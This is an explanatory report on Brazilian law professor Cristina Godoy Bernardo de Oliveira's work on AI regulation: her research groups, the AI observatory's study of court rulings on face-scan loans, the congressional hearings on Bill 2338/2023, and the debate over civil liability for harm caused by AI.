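# Cristina Godoy Bernardo de Oliveira on AI law, ethics and Brazil's AI bill

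## Oliveira's career and research groups

Cristina Godoy Bernardo de Oliveira is a Brazilian law professor who works on the regulation and ethics of artificial intelligence. Oliveira teaches at the University of São Paulo's law school in Ribeirão Preto (FDRP) and co-leads a research team at the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI). The team has read hundreds of rulings by Brazilian judges, who already decide disputes over AI without a law written for it. It also supplies legal research to the country's official AI observatory, and it took part in public hearings and wrote technical notes for legislators on Bill 2338/2023, which would create a general Brazilian AI law. A Commission of Jurists drafted the bill for the Senate, which passed it on 10 December 2024. The bill would impose stricter duties on systems that could do more harm. It would also ban real-time biometric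 identification in public spaces, with exceptions that *Protecting Persona Biometric Data* (2025) describes as limited, such as searches for crime victims and cases of imminent threat.

Oliveira has studied and taught mainly at the University of São Paulo. *Cristina Godoy Bernardo de Oliveira*, a profile on the website of FAPESP, São Paulo's state research funding agency, lists a law degree in 2006 and a doctorate in 2011, both from the university's Faculty of Law, and a teaching post at FDRP since 2011. Oliveira later did postdoctoral research at Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne in 2014–2015 and was an academic visitor at Oxford in 2015–2016.

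The same profile lists the university's innovation centre, INOVA, as Oliveira's affiliation on the most recent research proposal. This most likely reflects work at C4AI, which has its headquarters in the InovaUSP building, rather than a new post, and the university's record of a paper from March 2026 still places Oliveira at FDRP. Oliveira also has a newer tie to CIAAM, the university's Center of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, which appears with C4AI as Oliveira's affiliation on a 2024 conference paper.

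### The two law groups

Oliveira leads a research group on Law, Ethics and Artificial Intelligence, which the university has registered in the national directory of research groups kept by CNPq, Brazil's federal research council. Registration means that the university vouches for the group and its leader, but it brings no grant. The author note to an article by Oliveira and Guilherme Adolfo dos Santos Mendes in the law journal *Revista Jurídica* lists Oliveira as the group's leader. Mendes also teaches at FDRP and works as a federal tax auditor.

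The law and technology group, Tech Law, belongs to the Ribeirão Preto branch of the university's Institute of Advanced Studies (IEA-RP) and works more like an open seminar. People who want to attend fill in a form, Instituto de Estudos Avançados' *Inscrição para o Grupo TechLaw*, and receive an invitation to meetings on Google Meet. The group also holds public webinars. IEA-RP's *Uso da inteligência artificial pelo Poder Judiciário é tema de webinar* announced one on AI in the courts, to which the group invited the coordinator of Projeto Victor, an AI project at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court.

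Tech Law was running by the last quarter of 2022, when the university's magazine *Revista USP* identified Oliveira as the group's coordinator. Oliveira's article in that issue, *Desafios da regulação do digital e da inteligência artificial no Brasil* ("Challenges of regulating the digital and artificial intelligence in Brazil") (2022), is a good example of the legal side of the work. In it, Oliveira reviews Brazil's decrees, ordinances and digital strategies, compares them with the government's stated aims, and looks for what is missing.

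Cloud computing is the clearest case. The federal government had adopted a "cloud first" approach and in 2022 signed a framework agreement with Google Cloud. The Central Bank had set security requirements for financial institutions that use cloud services, but outside finance Oliveira found no rules on how to prevent cyberattacks on such services or limit the damage. Universities were therefore storing research data with foreign companies that were not subject to any specific Brazilian security standard. Oliveira thought the gap would be hard to close, because decrees of 2019 and 2021 had removed the legislature, the judiciary and outside organisations from the meetings of the committee that steers digital policy. The article calls for a specific law on cloud contracts, above all for public bodies. Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, already obliges companies to secure personal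 data, so the gap matters most for data that doesn't identify anyone, which includes much scientific and operational data.

Oliveira has also taught legislators' staff and the public. The São Paulo state legislature's institute, ILP, printed a volume of articles by the teachers of its course on AI regulation. Oliveira, Pedro Sberni Rodrigues and Tiago Augustini de Lima wrote a chapter on the limits and possibilities of different legal models.

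### The Center for Artificial Intelligence

C4AI is far larger than either law group. The university, FAPESP and IBM launched it in 2020 under the computer scientist Fabio Cozman. According to FAPESP's *Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI)*, most of its research is technical, covering language tools for Portuguese and Indigenous languages, climate and ocean prediction, and conversational agents. Oliveira works in another research area, on the state of AI and its impact on society.

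The team in that area was formerly called AI Humanity. The sociologist Glauco Arbix and the political scientist João Paulo Candia Veiga led it. C4AI's *AI Humanity* lists sixteen members, who come from sociology, engineering, communications and computing, from the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo and from the research institute CEBRAP. Oliveira is the only member from FDRP. C4AI's agenda for the team included studies of how AI changes job searches and recruitment, indicators of corporate ethics, the relation between the quality of public information and the quality of democracy, and guidelines for social robots. It also included an assessment of biometric techniques and the rules then emerging around them, a subject on which Oliveira later published.

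The team has since changed its leadership and taken the name OBIA@C4AI, after the observatory it works for. C4AI now lists Oliveira and Veiga as the team's leaders. Arbix went on leave as the centre's impact coordinator and Veiga became acting coordinator, according to C4AI's leadership page. The team's current description lists its interests as disinformation, regulation and ethical behaviour, and no longer mentions the labour market. A law professor is a more natural leader for this programme than for the old one. Oliveira, Cozman and Veiga have also written together on AI and Brazilian democracy.

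Some of the team's work is public discussion. C4AI's *Events History* (2022) lists Oliveira as a speaker with Manoel Galdino on accountability and public policy in April 2022, and with Rubens Beçak and others on AI and democracy.

FAPESP's grant for the centre ran from August 2020 to July 2025. CIAAM's *AI at USP* lists C4AI among the projects under way at the university, which suggests that the centre has continued beyond its first grant, but the list is undated.

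### The Brazilian AI observatory

OBIA, the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory, gathers data on who uses AI in Brazil and with what effects. The federal Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation created it. NIC.br, the executive arm of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), coordinates it, as NIC.br's *2nd Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory Seminar* (2025) explains, and its manager in May 2024 was Luiz Alexandre Reali Costa, whom Cetic.br's *Internet Sectoral Overview* interviewed that month. C4AI is one of several partners, alongside São Paulo's state statistics foundation and a federal centre for strategic studies. (The University of São Paulo has a separate Artificial Intelligence Observatory, which maps publications, patents and research funding.)

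Oliveira's team joined the observatory early, in June 2022. Ministry slides, gov.br's *OBIA* (2023), show the partners still working on basic questions: what to monitor and how to do it, how to organise a repository of documents and statistics, and how to keep a network of institutions together. The website went up in March 2024, with a public launch planned for that September, according to indicelatam.cl's *OBIA the Brazilian AI Observatory*.

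OBIA mainly measures AI adoption by sector, including education, business, government and health. Most of its indicators come from surveys and from data sets that other bodies make available. In 2025 it added two projects, which CGI.br (2025) presented at its April meeting. One uses a large language model to extract metadata and summaries from AI policy documents so that people can search them. The other is a hub where Brazil's AI centres, including C4AI, can share knowledge and resources. OBIA held its second seminar on 28 August 2025. In a 2026 publication, NIC.br's research centre, Cetic.br, describes OBIA as an interactive platform of sector indicators and mentions plans to publish the results of a survey on AI in the federal administration there.

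Surveys of this kind record what organisations report about their own use of AI, but they give little idea of the disputes that result. C4AI's team took on the study of these disputes. *On the Brazilian Observatory for Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Oliveira and colleagues, 2024), presented at a conference in Ljubljana in October 2024, sets out the method. The first author, Rafael Meira Silva, is at C4AI and CIAAM, and the other authors include Veiga, two members of OBIA's staff and a researcher from IRCAI, an AI research centre in Ljubljana.

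The team monitors all three branches of government. For the executive, a script searches the federal transparency portal for AI systems that public bodies buy or contract. For the judiciary, another script collects rulings from the São Paulo Court of Justice, the state's appeal court. Both scripts run on the 15th of each month. For the legislature, the group relies on people to attend hearings on Bill 2338/2023 and write technical notes. It hopes to extend this legislative work to state and municipal laws.

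The two scripts depend on a list of search terms. The group started with 226 AI-related terms that the OECD had drawn from scientific articles, open-source software and patents, and added the vocabulary of an international standard on AI concepts. Experts at Brazil's standards association selected and translated the terms. They dropped words that were too general, such as "transparency", which would have brought in a large number of cases on Brazil's freedom of information law. The final list has 103 terms in English and Portuguese.

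By 28 June 2024 the search had returned 13,064 rulings, and 45 of the 103 terms had produced at least one. The researchers then read 597 rulings closely and recorded fourteen items for each, including the judge, district, reasoning, outcome and the context in which the term appeared.

| Search term | Rulings read |
|---|---|
| Facial biometrics | 417 |
| Artificial intelligence (in Portuguese) | 163 |
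| Machine learning (both languages) | 10 |
| Artificial intelligence (in English) | 4 |
| Facial recognition | 1 |
| Facial expression recognition | 1 |
| Learning agent | 1 |

A single term accounted for seventy per cent of the rulings, and the typical dispute was about a loan. A bank said that a customer had signed a contract by face scan, and the court had to decide whether the contract was valid. Silva and colleagues found that courts upheld the contract in most cases, but that some similar cases ended differently depending on the judge. Rulings that mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning were often ordinary commercial or credit disputes in which the technology was not the main issue. Judges also used a few terms in ways unrelated to computers, such as "learning agent" in a psychological or social sense.

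The paper gives no rule for choosing the 597 rulings out of 13,064, so the 70% describes what the team read and may not hold for AI litigation in general. A keyword search also misses any case in which an automated system did the damage but the keyword never appears. All the rulings come from one state's appeal court. The disagreement between judges is the finding least affected by these limits, because it rests on comparing similar cases and does not depend on how common they are.

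Silva and colleagues conclude from it that Brazil needs clearer legal frameworks and judges who understand the technology better. The need for better-informed judges follows fairly directly. The need for clearer legal frameworks is more open to argument, since a binding precedent from a higher court could also make rulings on biometric loans consistent without a new statute. The paper ends with a preliminary scan of news coverage of AI and criminal law in Brazil, which found a mostly negative tone, but it is too brief to support much.

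The work on facial recognition began before the observatory's website existed and has continued since. In *Regulation and ethics of facial recognition systems*, Oliveira, Albuquerque and colleagues (2023) presented an earlier set of cases from the same court at a Brazilian conference on intelligent systems. The six authors came from law, the humanities and computing. The university's record lists the same six people for Oliveira, Arbix and colleagues (2026), *An analysis of facial recognition in banking disputes through data scraping*. This second paper appeared in March 2026 in *Applied Soft Computing*, a computer science journal and an unusual place for a study of consumer contracts.

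Oliveira's other recent technical paper, from September 2025, proposes an ontology (a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them) for people's consent to the use of their personal data on social media. The bibliography *Cristina Godoy Bernardo de Oliveira* lists it with the facial recognition studies and a 2021 proposal on AI ethics for financial technology companies. Records of these papers list people and faculties but no research groups, so it is hard to say which papers belong to the CNPq group and which to C4AI.

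## The Senate hearings and how Brazil should regulate AI

Brazil's AI bill began in 2022, when the Senate asked the Commission of Jurists to draft a single text to replace three earlier bills, from 2019, 2020 and 2021 (Senado Federal, 2022, transcript of 12 May). The commission considered one subject at a time. On 29 April, a panel discussed how the law should grade risks and which risks it should treat as unacceptable. João Paulo Candia Veiga, who now leads the C4AI team with Oliveira, was one of the panel's six invited speakers (Senado Federal, 2022, transcript of 29 April). The hearing on 12 May covered bias and discrimination, and the next day's began with liability for harm (Senado Federal, 2022).

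The jurists settled on risk-based regulation, under which a company's duties depend on how much harm its system could do. Ana Luíza Gomes (2026), in *A construção da governança algorítmica no Brasil*, a master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, sets out the main parts of their draft. A company would first have to assess the risk of its own system. Uses with "excessive" risk, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, would be banned. A high-risk system could go on the market only after an impact assessment. The company would have to publish the assessment's conclusions, leaving out trade secrets, and the system would be listed in a public database. For lower-risk systems, companies would have only general governance duties.

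The draft also gave rights to people affected by automated decisions. They could ask for an explanation and get it within fifteen days, with one extension allowed. They could also contest a decision and, in some cases, ask for a person to review it. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the jurists' text as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023.

### The Senate committee

The Senate created the CTIA on 15 August 2023 at Pacheco's request, according to the report of its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes. The committee also had to examine other AI bills, including one on how doctors, lawyers and judges may use AI. It was first given 120 days but took nearly sixteen months.

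The dissertation by Gomes covers fourteen of the committee's hearings, with 104 participants, 89 of them invited from outside. Software sorted the transcripts, about 1.4 million characters, into groups of passages that used similar words. The two largest groups were on innovation and the global context (35.5% of the material) and on governance and risk (33.1%). The percentages are little guide to which side people took, since critics and supporters of strict rules both talk about risk. By Gomes's count, 4.8% of the participants spoke for Indigenous people, Black people, workers or artists, and 26.9% were women. Gomes concludes that the process was technically successful but short on democratic legitimacy.

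Oliveira isn't on the list of 104, so the list gives no evidence that Oliveira testified to the committee. Oliveira's team did attend hearings and write technical notes on the bill. The similar name in the records of 18 October 2023 belongs to Fábio Borges de Oliveira, director of LNCC, a federal scientific computing laboratory.

That hearing, on universities and research, brought out much of the case against a detailed law. Senator Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, had requested it and chaired it. He announced five speakers, but only four spoke, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *6ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). All four came from computing.

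Fábio Borges praised the effort but thought the bill's definition of AI was badly worded. Borges also doubted that a law of this type would work, because personal data still leaked despite the LGPD, including hospital data that ended up abroad. Borges wanted the law to name its supervisory body instead of leaving the choice to the government, and suggested LNCC. André de Carvalho, who directs the University of São Paulo's mathematics and computing institute in São Carlos, was less worried about the dangers but asked for precise vocabulary, since a loose term could end up in court. De Carvalho said the drafters should not confuse "prediction", which in machine learning includes an immediate output such as a diagnosis, with a forecast of the future.

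The other two speakers worried about research. Antonio Rocha of the Fluminense Federal University argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not methods, because the same technique can be proper in medicine and improper in commerce, and a general rule would be wrong for some uses. He also saw no point in regulating personal data again, since the LGPD already covered it. Lisandro Granville of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul feared that a law meant to protect citizens from AI's effects could freeze investment in the research behind it and leave Brazil buying technology invented elsewhere.

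Rocha's first point is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a risk-based law is already organised largely by use, and the jurists' draft kept its heaviest duties for particular applications. The draft also provided for sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and for a copyright exception that covered research. Rocha's criticism applies better to the general duties, which cover every system regardless of its use.

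The committee then held hearings on the Federal Senate's list of "central aspects" of regulation, among them risk, liability and human oversight. Senator Gomes's office asked the public for comments between 24 April and 8 May 2024, and received more than 2,000 pages in only two weeks. On 17 May the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio), a research organisation in Rio de Janeiro, complained in its *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024) that the Senate hadn't published any of them.

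Senator Gomes presented a revised text in June 2024. That year, the committee also held a hearing on self-regulation and good practice, again at Pontes's request, to examine the bill and the rapporteur's latest report, according to the Senado Federal minutes. The committee scheduled its vote for 3 December, a year later than planned, as Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça* noted. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. Musicians and actors came to the chamber that day to support it, mainly because of its copyright rules, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*.

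### The Chamber of Deputies

The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up its own special committee. The committee held twelve hearings between May and September 2025, the first only to agree on a work plan. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) followed the hearings for Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights organisation, and counted the speakers by sector in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*.

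| Date in 2025 | Subject | Largest group of speakers | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Definitions and models of regulation | Business and civil society (33.3% each) | 16.7% |
| 17 June | Definitions and models of regulation | Business (42.8%) | None |
| 8 July | Fundamental rights | Business, civil society and academics (28.6% each) | 28.6% |
| 6 August | Governance | Government (57.1%) | None |
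| 12 August | Competitiveness | Business (66.7%) | None |
| 19 August | Infrastructure and sandboxes | Business (50%) | 25% |
| 26 August | Infrastructure and sandboxes | Academics (50%) | 50% |
| 2 September | Generative AI and copyright | Civil society (40%) | 20% |
| 9 September | Generative AI and copyright | Civil society (80%) | None |
| 16 September | Public services and critical infrastructure | Government (50%) | 25% |
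| 30 September | Public services and critical infrastructure | Government (42.8%) | 28.5% |

Over the whole series, 33.1% of the speakers came from business and 15% from academia. The true share for business is probably higher, because Rodrigues and colleagues counted the record industry's association and the book publishers' union as civil society. They acknowledge that the line between the two sectors is blurred.

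Oliveira very probably spoke at the session on 26 August. The report's list of participants has a "Cristina Godói" and a "Bernardo de Oliveira", both from the University of São Paulo, which looks like one name split in two. The table for that day lists six speakers, and the only one from the university is a "Bernardo de Oliveira" from the management committee of CIAAM, the AI centre to which Oliveira belongs. Rodrigues and colleagues made the speeches anonymous, so none of the arguments they summarise can be credited to Oliveira. The session was about computing infrastructure and sandboxes. Ideas on infrastructure from the whole series included shared public computing for start-ups and spreading data centres across the regions.

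Several disputes in the Chamber concerned the law's structure. Some speakers wanted separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products that companies build on them, comparing the models to an engine and the products to a car. Others found the risk categories, especially "excessive risk", too vague to plan around. Public bodies asked for lighter duties for small municipalities, while some experts and companies wanted the same rules for everyone. The academics agreed with one another more than most groups did. They treated fundamental rights as central and supported impact assessments.

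The *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) of the Chamber's Comissão Especial sobre o PL 2338/2023 set a deadline of 25 November 2025 for the committee's report and planned a committee vote by the end of that year. In June 2026 the report was still unfinished. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week and said that the Chamber also had to talk to the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). Those talks matter because the Senate must consider any changes the Chamber makes. On 16 July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. It is unclear whether the Chamber has returned to the bill since then, and in early December 2026 there was no report that it had become law.

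Deputies have started to advance parts of AI regulation through smaller bills. In June, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on AI consumers' rights that provides for human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). The same committee has approved Bill 6706/25, which would state in Brazil's internet law that data protection rules apply to the data AI systems use (Gazeta Digital, *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*, 2026). Rocha had told the Senate that the LGPD already did this. A committee vote doesn't make a bill law, but if the general bill stalls for good, Brazil could end up with AI rules scattered over several statutes.

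### How much to write into the law

Oliveira made her fullest argument for legislation before the bill existed, in the 2022 article in *Revista USP*, which called for a specific law on cloud contracts. The government does not need Congress to change most of the decrees and strategies that the article reviewed, and a strategy can promise secure cloud storage without obliging anyone to provide it.

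This is an argument for a statute on a defined problem. It doesn't show that Oliveira would want a long general AI law, although Oliveira has since called for AI regulation more broadly. The title of Oliveira and Lima's (2024) column on fake nude images, *Nudity Deep Fake e a necessidade de regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, refers to the need to regulate AI.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, made the broader case for the bill in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023). It argues that developers must build in transparency and diversity from the design stage, because otherwise AI will entrench existing discrimination in Brazil. It also argues that regulation helps innovation by opening a path to responsible use.

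Senator Pontes wanted a lighter law, and said at the October 2023 hearing that it should be "flexible enough and not restrictive, but also firm enough to protect people". Pontes proposed a shorter text with a table of risks that could be revised as the technology changed. Drawing on years of work in flight safety, the senator also warned that pilots who always rely on the autopilot may be unable to take over when it fails, and that AI could have the same effect in other professions. That is a good reason to train the people who supervise AI systems, since a law that only requires a human supervisor would not be enough.

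ABES (2023), the association of Brazilian software companies, objected more bluntly, telling the Senate that the bill's rules on liability and penalties would put Brazil's regulation "among the most rigid and restrictive in the world". It predicted that research and development would go elsewhere and that Brazil would become a consumer of technology, as it thought the European Union had in many cases. The worry is reasonable, because companies do consider legal risk when they choose where to build a product. But ABES was writing in November 2023, before the EU had adopted its AI Act and a year before the Senate passed its revised text, so its comparison may not apply to the current bill. Its forecast also doesn't show that investment has left.

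Since Pontes also wanted to protect people, the disagreement is about how much detail to put in the statute. Congress can write the rights and duties into it, where only another law can change them, or it can set the aims and let regulators write rules that they can revise.

The bill's own history is the best evidence for revisable rules. The jurists held their hearings before ChatGPT came out, and more than four years later their text, much revised, was still in Congress. If adding a high-risk use always required amending the law, the list of such uses would always be out of date. The case for revisability is much weaker for the rights, because a person refused a loan by a bank's system has the same reasons to want an explanation whichever kind of model made the decision.

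Revisable rules also have a drawback that their supporters in industry tend to pass over. Companies complained in both houses about legal uncertainty, and a table of risks that a regulator can change is harder to plan around than a list in a statute. Rules made inside the executive may also get less outside scrutiny, a problem suggested by Oliveira's criticism of the digital policy committee, which met without the legislature or the judiciary. Congress has been an imperfect forum too, as the unpublished comments of 2024 and the narrow range of speakers show, but it held its hearings in public and published the transcripts, so people can see who was missing.

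The text the Senate passed takes a middle course by listing high-risk uses in the law and allowing regulators to add new ones. The EU's AI Act is similar, since the European Commission can amend its list of high-risk uses. On the list of risks, the Senate's text is closer to Pontes's position than one would expect from the argument over the bill. The remaining dispute is mainly about rights and duties, for which the case for a statute is stronger.

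The middle course depends on a capable regulator. The Senate gave the coordinating role to the ANPD, the data protection authority, which would work with sector regulators. In the Chamber, some speakers thought this would overload the ANPD and create overlapping powers, and preferred a new body. Others replied that using existing agencies would be cheaper and legally safer. A new body would also have to build staff and expertise from nothing, and it would overlap with the ANPD whenever an AI system used personal data. The Senate's choice therefore seems better, if the ANPD gets the funding for it. Fábio Borges's complaint about the LGPD, that a good law does little if the authority behind it can't enforce it, applies here too.

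The Senate's text addresses only some of Oliveira's concerns. It would replace loose strategies with enforceable duties, as the 2022 article recommended. But it regulates AI systems and does not cover cloud contracts, so the gap the article found there would remain. It would also do little for the disputes over face-scan loans that made up most of the rulings Oliveira's team read. A right to an explanation helps people who want to know why a system made a decision, but these customers deny that they agreed to anything, and a court would still have to decide what the scan proves.

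## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm

Oliveira has argued for strict liability in accidents with self-driving cars, meaning a duty to compensate harm without proof that anyone was at fault. Emily Liene Belotti, Oliveira and João Paulo Candia Veiga make this argument in a chapter of Cantarini, Guerra Filho and Knoerr's *Direito e Inteligência Artificial* (2022), a collection on law and the philosophy of AI. They limit it to the early years of these cars on the market and accept that fault-based liability might become the better rule once enough studies have shown what tends to go wrong.

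Their main reason is the cost of proof. A software error may happen only once. To show that a programmer was careless, an injured person would need highly specialised experts, whom most victims could not afford and who might find nothing. The car's makers can bear the loss more easily because they can spread it over many people. The authors also think a fixed rule would help the makers, who would know in advance what they owed and might find it easier to get permission to put their cars on the road.

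The chapter sets aside the question of who should pay, but its reasoning points to the manufacturer. It cites Mercedes-Benz's statement in March 2022 that it would accept blame for accidents involving its level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a driver ready to take over. The chapter asks why other companies could not do the same, which would make a special compensation fund unnecessary. A voluntary promise is a weak precedent, though, because a company can choose which cars and conditions it covers, and one manufacturer's promise doesn't help a person hit by another's car.

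Oliveira returned to liability in the chapter on legal models, written with Pedro Sberni Rodrigues and Tiago Augustini de Lima and published in Instituto do Legislativo Paulista's *Inteligência Artificial e Regulação Estatal* (2023). They criticise what they call the classic model, in which courts apply existing law, mainly on civil liability and consumer protection, after a new technology has done harm. They grant that this law is backed by sanctions, but consider the model not very effective for AI because the outcome of a case is uncertain until the courts have settled on an approach. They single out health as an area where that uncertainty is dangerous. They don't choose between strict liability and fault. Neither chapter covers how a developer, an owner and a professional user should share the cost of an error.

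### The rules already in force

Under the general fault rule in Articles 186 and 927 of Brazil's Civil Code, a victim must prove the harm, a careless or deliberate unlawful act, and the causal link between them. This works well enough when someone acts on purpose, as the maker of a sexual deepfake does, but less well when a system has learned from data and even its developers can't explain why it produced a particular result.

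The sole paragraph of Article 927 adds strict liability where a statute provides for it or where the defendant's normal activity, by its nature, puts other people's rights at risk. The victim must still prove harm and causation, but not carelessness.

Lawyers disagree about how far the second situation covers AI. Belotti, Oliveira and Veiga find it puzzling to call self-driving cars a risky activity if they reduce accidents, though they conclude that a smaller risk is still a risk. They also write that strict liability applies only where a law expressly provides for it, and that liability otherwise depends on fault. That is too narrow, since the paragraph lets a judge apply strict liability to a risky activity that no statute names. But a victim would be unwise to count on this, because Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, told the Senate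 that the courts had made very little use of the clause.

The Consumer Code is stricter with businesses. Articles 12 and 14 make manufacturers and service providers liable, without proof of fault, for harm caused by defects. A product or service is defective if it is less safe than people can reasonably expect. The supplier can avoid liability by proving that there was no defect, or that only the victim or a third party was to blame. Article 14 makes an exception for independent professionals such as doctors, who are liable only if they are at fault. *A responsabilidade civil pelos danos causados por carros autônomos*, a thesis on self-driving cars, makes a similar distinction. It considers fault-based liability unsuitable for fully autonomous vehicles but keeps it for cases in which AI only assists a person.

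### The 2022 panel

The Commission of Jurists heard four specialists in civil liability on 13 May 2022. According to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), all four opposed the liability rule in Bill 21/2020, one of the bills the jurists were to replace. The bill made liability for AI generally depend on fault, except in consumer cases and claims against the state.

Mulholland made the best case for strict liability. Under a fault rule, the victim would have to find careless conduct by the developer inside a system whose decision process may not be visible. Asked whether strict liability would discourage innovation, Mulholland said people had predicted the same of the Consumer Code in 1990, yet companies kept developing products. That shows that strict liability doesn't stop innovation, but it doesn't show that no products were lost, because nobody knows which ones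 companies decided not to make. Mulholland's better reply is that a company under strict liability can still avoid paying if it shows that something else caused the harm.

Nelson Rosenvald, of the Brazilian Institute for Civil Liability Studies, saw a gap even in the Consumer Code. A supplier could argue that its robot had no defect because it had worked perfectly and the harm came from the machine's own unpredictable behaviour. Rosenvald proposed to close the gap by treating missing safeguards as defects. A developer would have to build in an automatic shutdown, for example, and keep updating the software while the technology was on the market. He also thought presumed fault, under which the defendant must prove it was not at fault, could work in some cases, especially where finding the failure takes expert investigation.

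Gisela Sampaio, a professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, distinguished between the people who build a system and those who use it. If forced to pick one rule for the builders, Sampaio would pick strict liability. A doctor who consults a medical app would be liable only for fault, because the doctor decides on the treatment and should check other sources. But the doctor could not avoid blame by pointing to the app.

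The panel was a poor test of the fault rule, since nobody there defended it and no developer spoke. It is more useful on a question that divides the speakers from Oliveira, which is whether an AI law should deal with liability at all. Anderson Schreiber, also of the State University of Rio de Janeiro, answered "de jeito nenhum" ("no way"). AI is a tool, Schreiber argued, and a single liability rule for it would make as little sense as one for every technique in medicine. Existing law already covered the new uses, and rules specific enough to improve on it would take over the whole bill. Mulholland agreed that liability should stay out. Sampaio wanted to see how the debate developed in Europe first. (The European Union has since dropped a planned directive on AI liability and extended its product liability rules to software.)

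Oliveira, Rodrigues and Lima take the opposite view in the São Paulo volume. They call the belief that Brazil already has enough laws a commonplace, and want the legislature to give judges rules for situations the old law did not foresee. Oliveira doesn't want one rule for everything either, and the chapter on cars criticises Bill 21/2020 for setting a general rule without justifying it. Oliveira and Schreiber therefore differ mainly on whether judges can work out the right rule for each use by themselves. The conflicting rulings on face-scan loans give Oliveira some support, although those cases concerned consent to a contract, not liability for harm.

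### How the bill's liability articles changed

The jurists did not follow the panel's advice to leave liability out of the bill. Article 27 of the 2023 bill required the supplier or operator of an AI system to compensate in full for any harm the system caused, however autonomous it was. Liability was strict for high-risk systems, and fault was presumed for the rest. Under Article 28, suppliers and operators were not liable if they proved that they had not marketed, used or profited from the system, or that the harm came only from the victim, a third party or an outside event.

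One of the other models before the Senate committee, a 2019 bill, would have treated every AI system as an aid to human decisions and made the person supervising it liable, as Senator Gomes (2024) notes in *Parecer*, the rapporteur's report. That rule would have been simple to apply, but it would have freed developers from liability for their own mistakes and placed it on users who may have had no way to spot the mistakes.

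The text that the Senate passed in 2024 dropped the two-level scheme and returned most of the question to existing law.

| Question | 2023 bill | Senate text of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Strict liability (Article 27) | Civil Code and special laws; the judge considers the system's risk and autonomy and the parties involved (Article 36) |
| Other systems | Presumed fault (Article 27) | Same as for high-risk systems (Article 36) |
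| Burden of proof | On the defendant to disprove fault, for systems that are not high-risk | The judge shifts it if the victim is in a weak position or the system makes proof too hard (Article 37) |
| Consumer cases | Consumer Code (Article 29) | Consumer Code (Article 35) |

The change frees developers from the automatic strict liability that ABES, the software association, had complained about. Victims lose a clear rule, but they may have less to prove. The 2023 bill shifted the burden of proof only for fault, and Mulholland and Sampaio had both told the jurists that causation would be harder to prove. Article 37 covers every requirement of liability, so a judge could also make the company prove that its system did not cause the harm.

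The weakness of the Senate's text is how much it leaves to the judge. One court could treat a system as a risky activity under Article 927 and another could ask for proof of fault, which is the uncertainty Oliveira, Rodrigues and Lima complained of. By June 2026 there was no Chamber version of these articles. Congress may also settle the matter through a separate Senate bill to reform the Civil Code, which has a chapter on AI that covers liability.

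### A hypothetical case: the missed diagnosis

Suppose a private hospital uses an AI system to read chest scans. The system marks a patient's scan as normal, and the hospital's radiologist agrees. Eight months later another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the first scan and has become harder to treat. The patient sues the radiologist, the hospital and the developer.

| Rule | What the patient must prove | What the defendants can prove to escape | Who would probably pay |
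|---|---|---|---|
| Fault (Civil Code) | Harm, causation and carelessness | That they took proper care | Whoever was careless, or nobody |
| Risky activity (Civil Code) | Harm, causation and that the activity is risky by nature | That something else caused the harm | Hospital or developer |
| Consumer Code | Harm and causation | That there was no defect, or that only the patient or a third party was to blame | Hospital or developer; the radiologist only if careless |
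| 2023 bill | Harm and causation | One of the defences in Article 28 | Hospital and developer, each for its part in the harm |
| Senate text of 2024 | As under current law, unless the judge shifts the burden | As under current law | As under current law |

Under the fault rule, the patient has the best chance against the radiologist, because another radiologist can check the work by looking at the same scan. To win against the developer, the patient would need to know how the company trained and tested the system. If everyone took reasonable care, the patient receives no compensation.

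The Consumer Code looks much better for the patient, who would still face two difficulties. No system finds every tumour, so the developer can argue that one miss doesn't make its product defective. And when the complaint is about a medical decision, Brazilian courts usually require proof that the doctor was at fault before they make the hospital pay. A public hospital would come under the Constitution, which makes the state strictly liable. But Rosenvald told the jurists that some courts still require fault when the state has failed to act, and missing a disease could count as such a failure.

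The 2023 bill would have avoided most of this, because its high-risk list included systems that help with diagnosis. The patient would have needed to show only that the system's mistake had made the illness worse. That can still be difficult, since some tumours would have been just as dangerous if doctors had found them eight months earlier. The bill might also have removed the fault rule for a self-employed doctor who used such a system, because the doctor could count as its operator.

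The same case gives the best argument for keeping the fault rule, though nobody made it at the panel. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 scanned patients with the disease, doctors working alone miss 100 tumours, 20 of them through carelessness, while doctors using the system miss only 50. A hospital without the system would pay for 20 cases under the fault rule, while a hospital with it could pay for up to 50 under strict liability, despite missing half as many tumours. Applying strict liability only to AI would therefore give hospitals a reason to avoid a tool that helps patients.

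The panel's speakers favoured compulsory insurance in principle. It would spread that cost but not remove it, and the hospital with the better results would still pay the larger premium.

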